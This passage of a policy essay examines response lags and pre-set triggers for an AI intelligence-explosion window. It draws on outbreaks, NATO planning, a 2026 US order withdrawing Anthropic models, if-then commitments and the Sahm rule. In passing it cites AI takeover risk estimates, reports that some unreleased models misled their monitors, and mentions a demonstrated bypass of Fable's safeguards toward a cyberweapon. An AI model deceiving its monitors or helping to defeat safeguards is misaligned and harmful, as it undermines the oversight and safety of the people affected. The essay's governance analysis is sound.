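
Averages also give heavy weight to long windows, where people had plenty of time anyway. In the original list, the 24-month window supplies 19 of the 27 usable months when the lag is five months. How much cutting the lag improves the chance of finishing the work depends on how long the work might take. If it could take anywhere from 1 to 32 months, the cut raises the overall chance of success from about 35 percent to 46 percent, and the six-month window accounts for three-quarters of the increase. If it takes at least four months, the overall chance rises by only about 4 points, none of it from the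 six-month window. So the possibility of a six-month window is a strong reason to hurry only if people could do something important in three months.

### Responses that lengthen the window

All these calculations treat the length of the window as given, but some responses aim to change it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said that if a really clear warning showed that the world was about to go from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI in 12 months, she would vote to make the transition take at least ten times as long. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

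This suggests an objection to counting usable months at all. If people can lengthen the window, they only need to act before it closes, even if little time is left, because their response will create more.

The objection works well for a complete halt. Suppose governments can stop AI development for ten years if they start before the window closes. With a five-month lag, a two-year window gives 139 usable months and a six-month window gives 121. Cutting the lag by two months adds less than 2 percent to either figure. But with a four-month window, the same cut raises usable time from zero to 121 months, because the halt now starts before the window closes.

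For a halt, then, the probability that the window is longer than the lag matters most. If windows of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months are equally likely, that probability is 75 percent for a five-month lag. It is still 75 percent for a three-month lag, because the shortest window closes just as the response arrives. If the lag were even a day under three months, the probability would be 100 percent. Months of effort to speed up the response might therefore achieve very little until one more day saved lets it fit within another possible window.

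If the response instead slows progress tenfold, the remaining W − L months become 10 × (W − L). In a one-year window, a five-month lag leaves 70 months and a three-month lag leaves 90. Each month of lag removes ten months of slower progress, so the time left when people act matters even more. Cotra prefers this kind of response because she thinks moving forward slowly is better than pausing for years and then making a sudden jump.

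Responses that give more time for safety work generally need more people to agree. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how much time several levels of political will might allow. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and action led by the US government one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead over its rivals, perhaps two to nine months. A five-month lag would use up about 4 percent of ten years, but more than half of a nine-month lead and all of a two-month one. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent with international cooperation and 75 percent if almost nobody makes an effort, though these cases differ in much more than time.

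International cooperation would probably also take longer to arrange. Suppose a company can turn its staff and computers to safety work in three months, while a treaty that slows progress tenfold takes ten months. In a one-year window, the company's response gives nine usable months, and the treaty gives 20 by stretching the last two months tenfold. In a ten-month window, the company's response still gives seven months but the treaty comes too late, so overestimating the window by two months could make the more powerful response worthless.

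The quick response and the treaty can also work together. Suppose the quick response halves the overall pace of AI progress from the third month. By the time the treaty arrives in the tenth month, AI has made six and a half months' worth of progress at the original pace. Five and a half months' worth remain, which the treaty stretches to 55 months, compared with 20 if the treaty had acted alone. A modest early response could be most valuable because it gives a slower, stronger one time to arrive.

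However, a single company probably could not halve the overall pace, because its rivals would carry on. *Slowing AI* also points out that a leading company that gives up its lead now cannot use it to slow down later, when slowing down might matter more. Coordination among the leading companies would avoid some of this loss but add to the agreement lag.

Extra time can also bring dangers. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that the longer the world stays in a critical period, the more chances someone has to steal a powerful model and the more chances dangerous capabilities have to spread, so staying there without doing useful work could make things worse. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful that governments could restrain development, because advanced AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a very specific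 supply chain. But it also warns that such efforts face serious barriers and can do more harm than good.

Bostrom also counts the deaths that would occur during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he finds that under a wide range of assumptions the best pause after AGI becomes available is short, often months or a few years. People who give great weight to future generations could reasonably accept a much longer delay. In either case, ten extra years are not necessarily ten times as valuable as one.

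An agreement might also not last. A member of the *AI 2040* team, replying to a reader of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, put the chance that the US–Chinese deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at around 50 percent. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal failed, companies might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so everything would go faster. The plan tries to prevent this by requiring that, if the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centers built since it began.

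If that safeguard failed, the second window could be shorter than the first, and a five-month lag would take a larger share of it. But the lag might also be shorter. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials in each government in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War. If they were still in those jobs when the deal collapsed, they would not have to start from nothing.

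## Whether the lag is fixed

If experience makes officials faster, the same governments could have a shorter lag in a later window than in an earlier one. The calculations so far don't account for this, because they use a five-month lag for windows of every length.

The case for triggers depends heavily on its second premise, that the response lag does not shrink just because the window is shorter. If people respond four times as fast when a danger moves four times as fast, they lose the same share of a short window as of a long one.

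### A fixed part and a part that scales

The formula L = a + bW allows for both a fixed lag and one that shrinks with the window. L is the total lag, W is the length of the window, a is the fixed delay, and b is the fraction of the window taken up by delays that shrink in proportion to it. The share of the window lost is L/W = b + a/W, so only the fixed delay makes that share larger when the window is shorter.

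The table compares two invented sets of values, with all times in months.

| Window | Lag if a = 3 and b = 0.1 | Share lost | Lag if a = 0 and b = 0.225 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.4 | 22.5% | 5.4 | 22.5% |
| 12 | 4.2 | 35% | 2.7 | 22.5% |
| 6 | 3.6 | 60% | 1.35 | 22.5% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 85% | 0.9 | 22.5% |

Both sets give a lag of 5.4 months in a two-year window, so someone who had seen only two-year emergencies could not tell them apart. In a six-month window, the set with the fixed three months leaves 2.4 usable months, and the set without a fixed part leaves more than 4.6. The fixed part also makes the response come too late in any window shorter than about 3.3 months, whereas without it some time always remains.

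The lag could depend on the length of the window, even though nobody can know that length in advance, if evidence arrives faster when AI moves faster. Suppose officials become convinced once AI has covered a tenth of the distance to the point of no return. At a steady pace, that takes about ten weeks in a two-year window and less than three weeks in a six-month one. If progress accelerates, the first tenth of the distance takes more than a tenth of the time, so b is larger, but the lag still scales with the window. By contrast, a company that reports every quarter adds up to three months in either window.

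To measure a and b, researchers would need records of the same institutions handling many emergencies that differed only in speed. Nobody has such records. Those of disease outbreaks come closest, because the same health ministries handle both fast and slow diseases and record the dates.

### Outbreaks and the 7-1-7 target

Public health agencies have a target for these delays called 7-1-7. Under it, a health system should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its start, notify the responsible authority within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early actions within 7 days of the notification. The actions include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, and starting to protect the affected communities.

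Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Health systems met the detection target in 54 percent of them, the notification target in 71 percent, the response target in 49 percent, and all three in only 27 percent. Detection took from less than a day to 157 days, and the early response took up to 72 days.

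Much of this variation depended on the type of disease.

| Type of event | Number | Median days to detect | Median days to complete early response | Met all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral hemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Diseases spread by insects and ticks | 5 | 38 | 4 | 1 |
| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 16 | 31 | 0 |
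| Other | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Health workers completed the early response to hemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, in a median of 3 days, compared with 31 days for measles, polio and yellow fever. A tenfold difference within the same five countries is hard to reconcile with a fixed lag. Some of the difference may come from the work required, since a vaccination campaign takes longer to start than isolating a few patients. Each group also contains few events, and officials chose which ones to include, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

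Health workers did not, however, detect hemorrhagic fevers especially quickly, even though these are among the most frightening diseases on the list. The obstacle officials mentioned most often was that health workers had not suspected the disease.

A much larger study from Thailand found the same split. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025, half of which met the full target. For the diseases Thailand classes as dangerous, officials met the response target 99 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for all events. They met the detection target only 71 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent overall. People seem to act faster when they know a disease is dangerous, but this can't speed up their work before they have noticed the disease.

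The African and Brazilian cases also show that much of the response lag can come after the first action. Bochner and colleagues found that officials typically began at least one action on the day they received the report, but needed eight days to complete all seven. The most common obstacle at this stage was obtaining money and other resources, followed by shortages of medicines or protective equipment and delays in laboratory confirmation. Bochner and colleagues also cite an earlier study in Nigeria, where a standing fund for outbreak investigations made responses faster.

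The 7-1-7 target has no separate interval for agreement. A health ministry can usually investigate an outbreak and treat the sick without first persuading a legislature. That changes once a disease calls for measures that disrupt everyone's life.

### Seven weeks in early 2020

On December 31, 2019, Chinese authorities publicly reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, where people had been falling ill for weeks. China locked down the city on January 23. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on January 30, thirty days after the report. On March 19, California became the first US state to order all its residents to stay at home, and Britain's prime minister announced a national lockdown on March 23.

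In both places, at least seven weeks passed between the international declaration and the main restrictions. The declaration ended the WHO's own recognition lag, but many politicians elsewhere still doubted that the disease would overwhelm their hospitals, and those who believed it had to win support for closing schools and businesses. The dates show that most of the delay can come after an official alarm, but we can't tell from them alone how much of the seven weeks was due to doubt and how much to the need to win support.

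Experience made a difference in Taiwan, which had reorganized its epidemic command after the SARS outbreak of 2003. It began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on the day of the first report. Officials had already thought through this small precaution and could take it without being certain about the new disease.

In *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020) used a model to estimate that introducing the same restrictions in China one week earlier would have reduced the number of cases by 66 percent, two weeks earlier by 86 percent and three weeks earlier by 95 percent.

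By that estimate, each week of delay roughly tripled the outbreak, equivalent to cases doubling every four and a half days. If cases had doubled twice as fast, the same week would have multiplied them almost ninefold, so a fixed delay does more harm when the danger grows faster.

But the model assumes that people would have accepted the same restrictions when there were a third as many cases. Governments often wait until the number of sick or dead becomes alarming, and a disease that doubles twice as fast reaches any given number in half the time. The part of the lag spent waiting for that number therefore shrinks in proportion to the window. Once a government decides to act, it still needs time to write orders, find equipment and tell the public, and that time does not shrink when the disease spreads faster.

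Both parts of the formula therefore appear in an epidemic. The part that shrinks is less dependable in an AI emergency, because research could accelerate greatly inside a data center without producing any casualties to count.

### NATO's assumed delay

Cold War military planners had to quantify a similar problem. NATO, the Western alliance, feared that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would mobilize to invade West Germany and that NATO countries would start preparing too late.

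Thomson's *An Unfavorable Situation* (1988), a RAND study, described such scenarios by the number of days each side prepares before the attack. In a "5/1" scenario, the Warsaw Pact prepares for five days and NATO for only the last one. In a "10/5" scenario, the Pact prepares for ten days and NATO for the last five. NATO therefore loses four of the five days (80 percent) in the first scenario and five of the ten (50 percent) in the second. With days in place of months, these two points fit L = a + bW with a = 3 and b = 0.2. On this line, NATO would lose a fixed three days plus a fifth of the warning period.

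Thomson thought that in the 5/1 scenario NATO would probably suffer a decisive defeat, perhaps within a week, but that two more days of preparation might avert it. In the 10/5 scenario, NATO could form a continuous defensive line, though it might still lose 100 to 200 kilometers of territory in northern Germany over a few weeks.

In *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, Lussier (1988) assumed that NATO would start mobilizing immediately, four days late or seven days late, depending on the scenario. With no delay, the Warsaw Pact's ground forces remained weaker than NATO's for the first 40 days. With a seven-day delay, they were briefly more than 3.7 times as strong as NATO's. The scenarios also differed in which allies fought and how quickly the least prepared Soviet divisions became ready, so the delay does not explain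 the whole difference.

These lags are assumptions that were never tested, because the Pact never invaded. They are useful here because they show where the planners expected the time to go. Lussier attributed the delay to difficulty in recognizing that the Pact was mobilizing or to political indecision within NATO. Thomson thought reacting to warnings was probably more important than collecting them, since intelligence agencies would likely see plenty of signs. Thomson's suggestions included involving politicians in military exercises and improving communications and procedures, but Thomson added that no such measure could guarantee a quick decision.

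Gradual preparations worried Thomson too. In one scenario, the Soviet Union spends several months recalling reservists for training and sending them home. NATO either misses this or does nothing, because the training looks innocuous and a response might seem provocative. When the crisis comes, NATO still has five days to prepare, but it faces a much stronger opponent. A gradual speed-up in AI research could have a similar effect, with no single week in which drastic action seemed reasonable.

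After the decision, the army still had to move. Thomson estimated that Soviet divisions from the western Soviet Union would spend about two days on trains to the front but need a week in all, because they also had to load, switch to a different railroad gauge, unload, drive the last stretch and organize for combat. Urgency could shorten some of this work, but deciding faster could not eliminate it.

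Years of preparation could shorten the lag. The United States stored equipment for six divisions in Europe, so it only had to fly in the soldiers. Official plans called for ten American divisions to be in place within ten days, though Thomson thought two to three weeks more realistic. Lussier cites official estimates of 11 weeks for the US reserve divisions, which had to get ready at home and then cross the ocean.

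NATO still has this problem after the end of the Warsaw Pact. New Eastern Europe (2026) describes a model in which Russia can have three brigades at the border within three days, while the European members of NATO need at least five days. Russia's heavy armor arrives on the second day and NATO's on the seventh, partly because European equipment has to cross several national borders. The Europeans have more total strength, but in the model Russia takes territory before they can use it.

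The comparison with AI fails in one important way, because hurrying weakens a military attack but nothing similar makes a faster intelligence explosion less dangerous. In Thomson's 5/1 scenario, the Soviet follow-on forces have barely begun to move when the war starts, which makes the attack a great gamble. NATO's shortest warnings would therefore have come with the weakest attacks.

### Three years or one Friday evening

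People often cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of how slowly governments move. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, but it did not enter into force until August 2024, and most of its obligations were due to apply later still. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the proposal, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models during negotiations.

The US government acted much faster in 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Fable was a more restricted version of Mythos for the general public. The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic could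 not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces the cybersecurity abilities of its Mythos model |
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order for voluntary government vetting of advanced models |
| Week of June 8 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department orders the restrictions |
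| June 26 | The department lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The department removes the restrictions |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

The reason for the order is still disputed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

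A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's reaction to the concerns had led to the order (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes two other explanations. Some people think the order came because Anthropic shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others see it as another step in the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic, which began over limits on how the Pentagon could use the company's models.

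If Amazon's demonstration prompted the order, the government took a few days at most to respond. The Cryptonomist (2026), a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source for this, is the most specific about the timing. It reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House two days after Fable's release. On June 12, AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that Anthropic had released Fable that week, so the warning may have come only a day or two before the order. The Cryptonomist also reports that senior officials held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between the warning and the order.

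The lag is longer if it is measured from April, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. Center for American Progress counts the administration's steps from that point, and the order came between six and ten weeks later. For part of that time, the White House was resisting tighter oversight. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump first delayed an order setting up a voluntary reporting system, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later he signed a slimmer version that ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days after that, the Commerce Department blocked the two models.

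The lag could be measured from an even earlier date. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that in January 2025 the administration discarded Biden-era tools designed to reveal such risks. Keeping them might have shortened the recognition lag in 2026.

The department could act so quickly because it probably didn't need a new law. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on export rules under a 2018 statute. These let it impose a license requirement at once by sending a company a letter, without the usual public notice and comment. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is doubtful whether the rules cover someone abroad using a model that runs on American servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend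 them to foreign remote access.

Comparing the AI Act's three years with the American response's one evening overstates the difference in speed, because Europe was creating new powers while the United States was using one that Congress had created eight years earlier. The Act now lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, so a future European response need not take three years.

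The order shortened the agreement lag most, because a few officials could decide without asking Congress, other governments or Anthropic. Mobilization was also quick, since the company only had to switch something off. Recognition was quick because Fable was publicly available and a partner with the skill to test it could contact the White House directly. Those conditions might not hold in a dangerous window, since nobody outside Anthropic could have run the same test on a model the company kept internal.

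Acting quickly also had drawbacks. Rozenshtein notes that barring foreign employees could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. AP reported that the letter did not explain the government's security concerns, so Anthropic and its competitors could not tell from it what would satisfy the government. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that within two weeks the department had decided the safeguards were adequate for certain trusted partners. Access to Fable returned nineteen days after the order, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

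The government acted first and left part of the argument about what the danger was and what would fix it until afterward. That may be the right order in an emergency, because the model stays off while people argue. But a nineteen-day restriction would protect people for only a small part of a six-month window, and a government that reverses itself may find it harder to act the next time.

The next case came quickly. On June 26, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI said it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor. This time the restriction was in place at launch instead of days afterward. OpenAI had apparently learned what to expect from a single confrontation involving another company, but the written rules lagged well behind. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto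 AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that in mid-October, more than four months after Trump's order called for a vetting framework, the administration had still not published one.

The June order is also a limited guide to what governments would do about an intelligence explosion, because it concerned hacking with a finished product. Anthropic's American staff could keep using the models for research, so the order did not directly stop AI from speeding up its own development.

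### What pressure can and cannot shorten

Urgency shortened some of these delays greatly and others hardly at all, so the second premise holds only in a weaker form. Part of the lag does not shrink when the window is shorter, and its size depends on who has to notice the problem, who has to agree to act and what has to be mobilized.

Recognition should get somewhat easier when AI progress is faster, because a big change stands out from the noise sooner. If researchers can spot a speed-up once AI is a certain distance ahead of the old trend, one that pulls away five times as fast should be visible in a fifth of the time. But they still have to get the data and check it, and faster progress would not by itself have shortened the sixteen weeks the public waited for METR's review of Anthropic's July models. If a company kept its results secret, outsiders might see no trend at all.

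AI could help shorten the lag by reading the evidence, comparing it with past trends and explaining it to officials who lack the expertise. It would get better at this as it advanced, so it might be most useful in the windows when AI advanced fastest. But officials would be relying on AI systems when the main question was whether such systems could be trusted, and some unreleased models have reportedly misled the people monitoring them. An official would want a person to check the analysis, and that person would read no faster than before.

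The time needed to reach agreement varies most from one response to another. A department that already has the power to act can decide in days, and rehearsals could make its officials readier to use that power. If the response needs other countries, each will have its own view of the evidence and reasons to wait. NATO had 16 members in 1988, all committed to defending one another, and Thomson still expected that one or more might hesitate in a crisis. The United States and China have no such commitment on AI. Fear of falling behind China had already held up a voluntary reporting system in Washington. A faster race would probably make that fear worse, so a shorter window could lengthen the lag for responses that depend on rivals.

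Mobilization is shortest when the response is to stop something. Anthropic withdrew two models in hours, and it could presumably halt a training run about as fast. Moving AI labor to safety research might also be quick once executives had agreed, because a company can assign computing power to new work without moving any hardware. Inspectors, like NATO's reserve divisions, take longer to mobilize. Someone has to recruit them, train them and get them into data centers, possibly in another country, and few of those steps get faster when the danger develops faster.

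The choice of response can therefore matter as much as the length of the window. Suppose that the fixed three months in the first example consist of one month each for recognition, agreement and mobilization, and that b is still 0.1. If a government can use a power it already has, it skips the month of agreement, and the share lost in a six-month window falls from 60 percent to 43 percent. If it needs a foreign rival's consent and this adds two months, the share rises to 93 percent, leaving less than two weeks. In a two-year window, the same two responses would use up 18 and 31 percent.

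## What a trigger set in advance replaces

A government that already has a power can skip the argument over whether to create it. A trigger also settles, before the emergency, when the government will use that power and for what.

Every trigger has five parts: a measured quantity, a threshold, an action, someone who must take the action, and a default that applies if nobody decides anything. In a dormitory fire alarm, for example, a detector measures smoke, and the siren starts when the smoke reaches a set density. The students must then leave the building, and the university police make sure they do. By default, the siren keeps going until someone switches it off.

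Many things that sound like triggers lack some of these parts. The forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 doesn't commit anyone to act when one does. A company may promise to use a fifth of its computing power for safety, but without a condition, the promise gives nobody a reason to do more when the danger grows. The WHO, the responsible body, raised an alarm in January 2020, but its declaration did not oblige any government to close a school.

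The default is easy to forget, but it determines whether training continues while officials deliberate. Suppose one rule lets a company continue a training run past the threshold unless officials stop it, and another halts the run unless officials approve it. If officials argue for three weeks, the company can keep training during that time only under the first rule.

### The three lags under a trigger

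Recognition normally ends when an actor comes to believe that the window has opened. With a trigger set in advance, nobody has to believe this, because the response depends on a measurement. The remaining recognition lag is the time the measured quantity takes to reach the threshold, plus the wait for the next measurement and the time needed to analyze it. The first of these delays depends on the indicator, since some indicators that AI companies track move much earlier than others. If the threshold is low enough, the response can begin before the window opens, but a lower threshold also causes more false alarms.

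A trigger set in advance moves the agreement lag to an earlier date. People still have to argue about how serious the danger is and what to do about it, but they do so when a month of argument does little harm.

The early argument is also easier because, as Grace points out, people can write a cautious rule long before an emergency without looking frightened. The rule also protects the people who later carry it out. The officer who clears a dormitory doesn't look frightened, because he is following a protocol and would get into trouble for ignoring it.

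People can also bind themselves this way. In Grace's example, a person says he isn't too worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm rings. When it rings, he can leave without seeming especially afraid. Grace doubts this explains much about real fire alarms, but thinks people do approach dangers like AI this way, especially if they fear getting used to a threat that grows slowly.

A rule can also settle how strongly to respond, which evidence alone rarely does. Two people may agree that something is wrong while one wants to investigate and the other wants to jump out of the window. Setting the rule in advance removes the embarrassment of reacting, but the rule may still be wrong. Grace warns that the authority behind an alarm may not judge the danger any better than anyone else, and dormitory alarms can empty a building over burned toast.

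Mobilization takes less time only if staff, money and legal powers are ready. NATO could put American divisions into Germany faster because their equipment was already there. A rule about when to send the soldiers would not have shortened the time needed to ship their tanks across the Atlantic.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

The best-known triggers in AI are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. An AI developer or a regulator commits that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if necessary to ensure they are. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire.

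His main example is a model that could advise an amateur on making a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophe. The developer may then deploy it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

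Under this default, the developer bears the consequences of being unprepared. The commitment also leaves no room for a mobilization lag, since the protections must be in place by the time the model has the capability. Karnofsky therefore expects developers to forecast when their models will reach a tripwire, and to hire staff and build protections with that date in mind. They can also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

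People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can accept the same commitment. Those who expect it soon will see the commitment as providing important protections, and those who think it is decades away will expect it to require little more than some testing. Both groups still have to agree that the capability that triggers the commitment would be dangerous and that the protections would be worth imposing.

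Some early commitments left part of that argument for later. In the versions Karnofsky reviewed, OpenAI's framework barred the company from deploying a model whose risk remained above "medium" after protections, and from developing it further if the risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible protections but let the company match them case by case. In an emergency, its managers would have known they had to act but would still have had to agree on which protections to use.

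The "if" in these commitments is difficult to test. Most tests in 2024, such as answering questions about biology, were much easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails an easy test is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed pairing each tripwire with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe but equally difficult laboratory task. A model that succeeded might still be unable to help with a real weapon, but no practical test could establish that. Karnofsky argues that people should then act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

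The hardest tests also make it easier to design quick ones, because any skill a model would need for the hard test can be tested on its own. A model that lacks the skill doesn't have to take the hard test.

Limit evals can take too long for a short window. A faithful test of what an amateur can do in six months could take six months. Karnofsky notes that some research tasks also take months to play out, which is a problem for his tripwire on AI R&D. An AI system crosses that tripwire if it can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or if it leads by any means to a dramatic acceleration over the pace of 2022 to 2024. Cheap tests that give results within days may be more useful during the window, even though a skeptic could dispute them more easily.

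Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. But he describes the framework as experimental and says that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep the risks low. Fields with records of many emergencies are a better first place to look for evidence that triggers save time.

### A rule for spotting recessions

In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed that the US government send everyone money automatically at the start of a recession. *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (Sahm, 2019) sets the trigger at a three-month average unemployment rate at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. The Internal Revenue Service would then pay every adult the same amount, plus half as much for each child, for a total of 0.7 percent of GDP. Under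 the fully automatic version, the payments would go out without another vote.

The condition became known as the Sahm rule. Sahm calculated that, using the figures available at the time, the six recessions before 2019 would have met it within three months of their start on average. The table compares the months in which the condition was met with the announcements listed by NBER, whose list does not go back to the recession of the mid-1970s. The lead is counted from the beginning of the following month, when the unemployment figures come out.

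| Last month before the recession | Rule met in | NBER committee announced the peak | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | April 1980 | June 3, 1980 | 1 month |
| July 1981 | November 1981 | January 6, 1982 | 1 month |
| July 1990 | November 1990 | April 25, 1991 | 5 months |
| March 2001 | June 2001 | November 26, 2001 | 5 months |
| December 2007 | April 2008 | December 1, 2008 | 7 months |

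The rule would have been almost four months faster than the committee on average. The committee is slower partly because it waits for enough data to avoid major revisions later, as NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* explains. Using the rule means accepting more mistakes in return for speed.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found that the Sahm rule had given a signal by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. It had also given a signal before two of those recessions began, and a false signal in November 1976.

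The Sahm rule gave another signal in July 2024, when the three-month average unemployment rate stood 0.53 points above its low. Sahm had already warned that the rule was probably overstating the job market's weakness because the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of workers (Fortune, 2024). Unemployment can rise because people lose their jobs or because more people start looking for one, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two. On the day of the signal, Sahm said she was not concerned that a recession was under way (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*).

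She appears to have been right. As of June 2026, the most recent peak the committee had identified was still February 2020, and FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* had fallen to 0.10 points by May. If her proposal had been law, the government would have sent out roughly $200 billion in 2024 to fight a recession that didn't happen.

Congress never enacted the payments, so the rule's warning in 2024 had no action attached to it. Its record is good evidence that a simple threshold can shorten recognition, but it doesn't show that an automatic payment would have arrived on time. Sahm's account of 2008 suggests why preparation would have mattered. The president signed that year's stimulus law on February 13, but the payments went out between May and July. The IRS had estimated that it would need 60 days just to program its systems after legislators settled the details, and it couldn't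 send payments during the busiest part of the tax season.

Sahm also offered a version in which Congress decides the size and recipients of the payments in advance but still votes when unemployment reaches the threshold. The IRS could prepare just as thoroughly. The vote would bring back part of the agreement lag, but in 2024 it would have given legislators a chance to consider her doubts.

The rule is hard to copy mainly because Sahm could choose her threshold by looking at half a century of recessions, while nobody has a list of past AI windows from which to choose one. Even for recessions, the Congressional Research Service points out that the sample is small and that no theory explains why half a point should be the dividing line. The rule also gives little indication of how bad a recession will be. Unemployment rose by similar amounts at the start of the 2001 and 2008 recessions, but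 then rose more than twice as far in the later one. A trigger based on the speed of AI research would have the same limitation, because a doubling of the pace could be the start of an intelligence explosion or the most that the available chips allow.

### Cash before a flood

*The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) studied a United Nations program in Bangladesh that sent cash to very poor households along the Jamuna River in 2020, when forecasts predicted an extreme flood. The agencies had agreed in advance which forecasts would trigger action and what they would do, and a UN emergency fund had set aside the money.

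The trigger had two stages. On July 4, forecasters gave a more than 50 percent chance of very high water in about ten days, and the World Food Programme began phoning households to check who was eligible. On July 11, a forecast for five days ahead also predicted very high water, which committed the agency to paying. The first payments went out on July 14, three days before the predicted peak at the central gauge. In the previous year's severe flood, cash from the same fund reached people 100 days after the peak.

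Each household received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food. The researchers couldn't assign the payments at random during an emergency, but they still had a comparison group. In its haste, the agency had signed up only one of the country's 16 mobile-money companies, so eligible families without a working account at that company got nothing. Ten to twelve weeks later, the researchers surveyed 6,803 households from the paid group and 2,235 from the unpaid one.

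| Outcome | Unpaid households | Effect of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | +6 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 points |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | +0.4 |

In a later survey of part of the sample, 29 percent of unpaid households recalled going at least one full day without food during the flood. Paid households were 62 percent less likely to say so. The researchers found no clear improvement in the quality of adults' diets or in how much families had to borrow.

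These are modest benefits from a small payment, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. Paid households were also slightly better educated. Among people with no schooling, the gains in welfare were similar, but the effects on preparation and lost property were no longer statistically significant.

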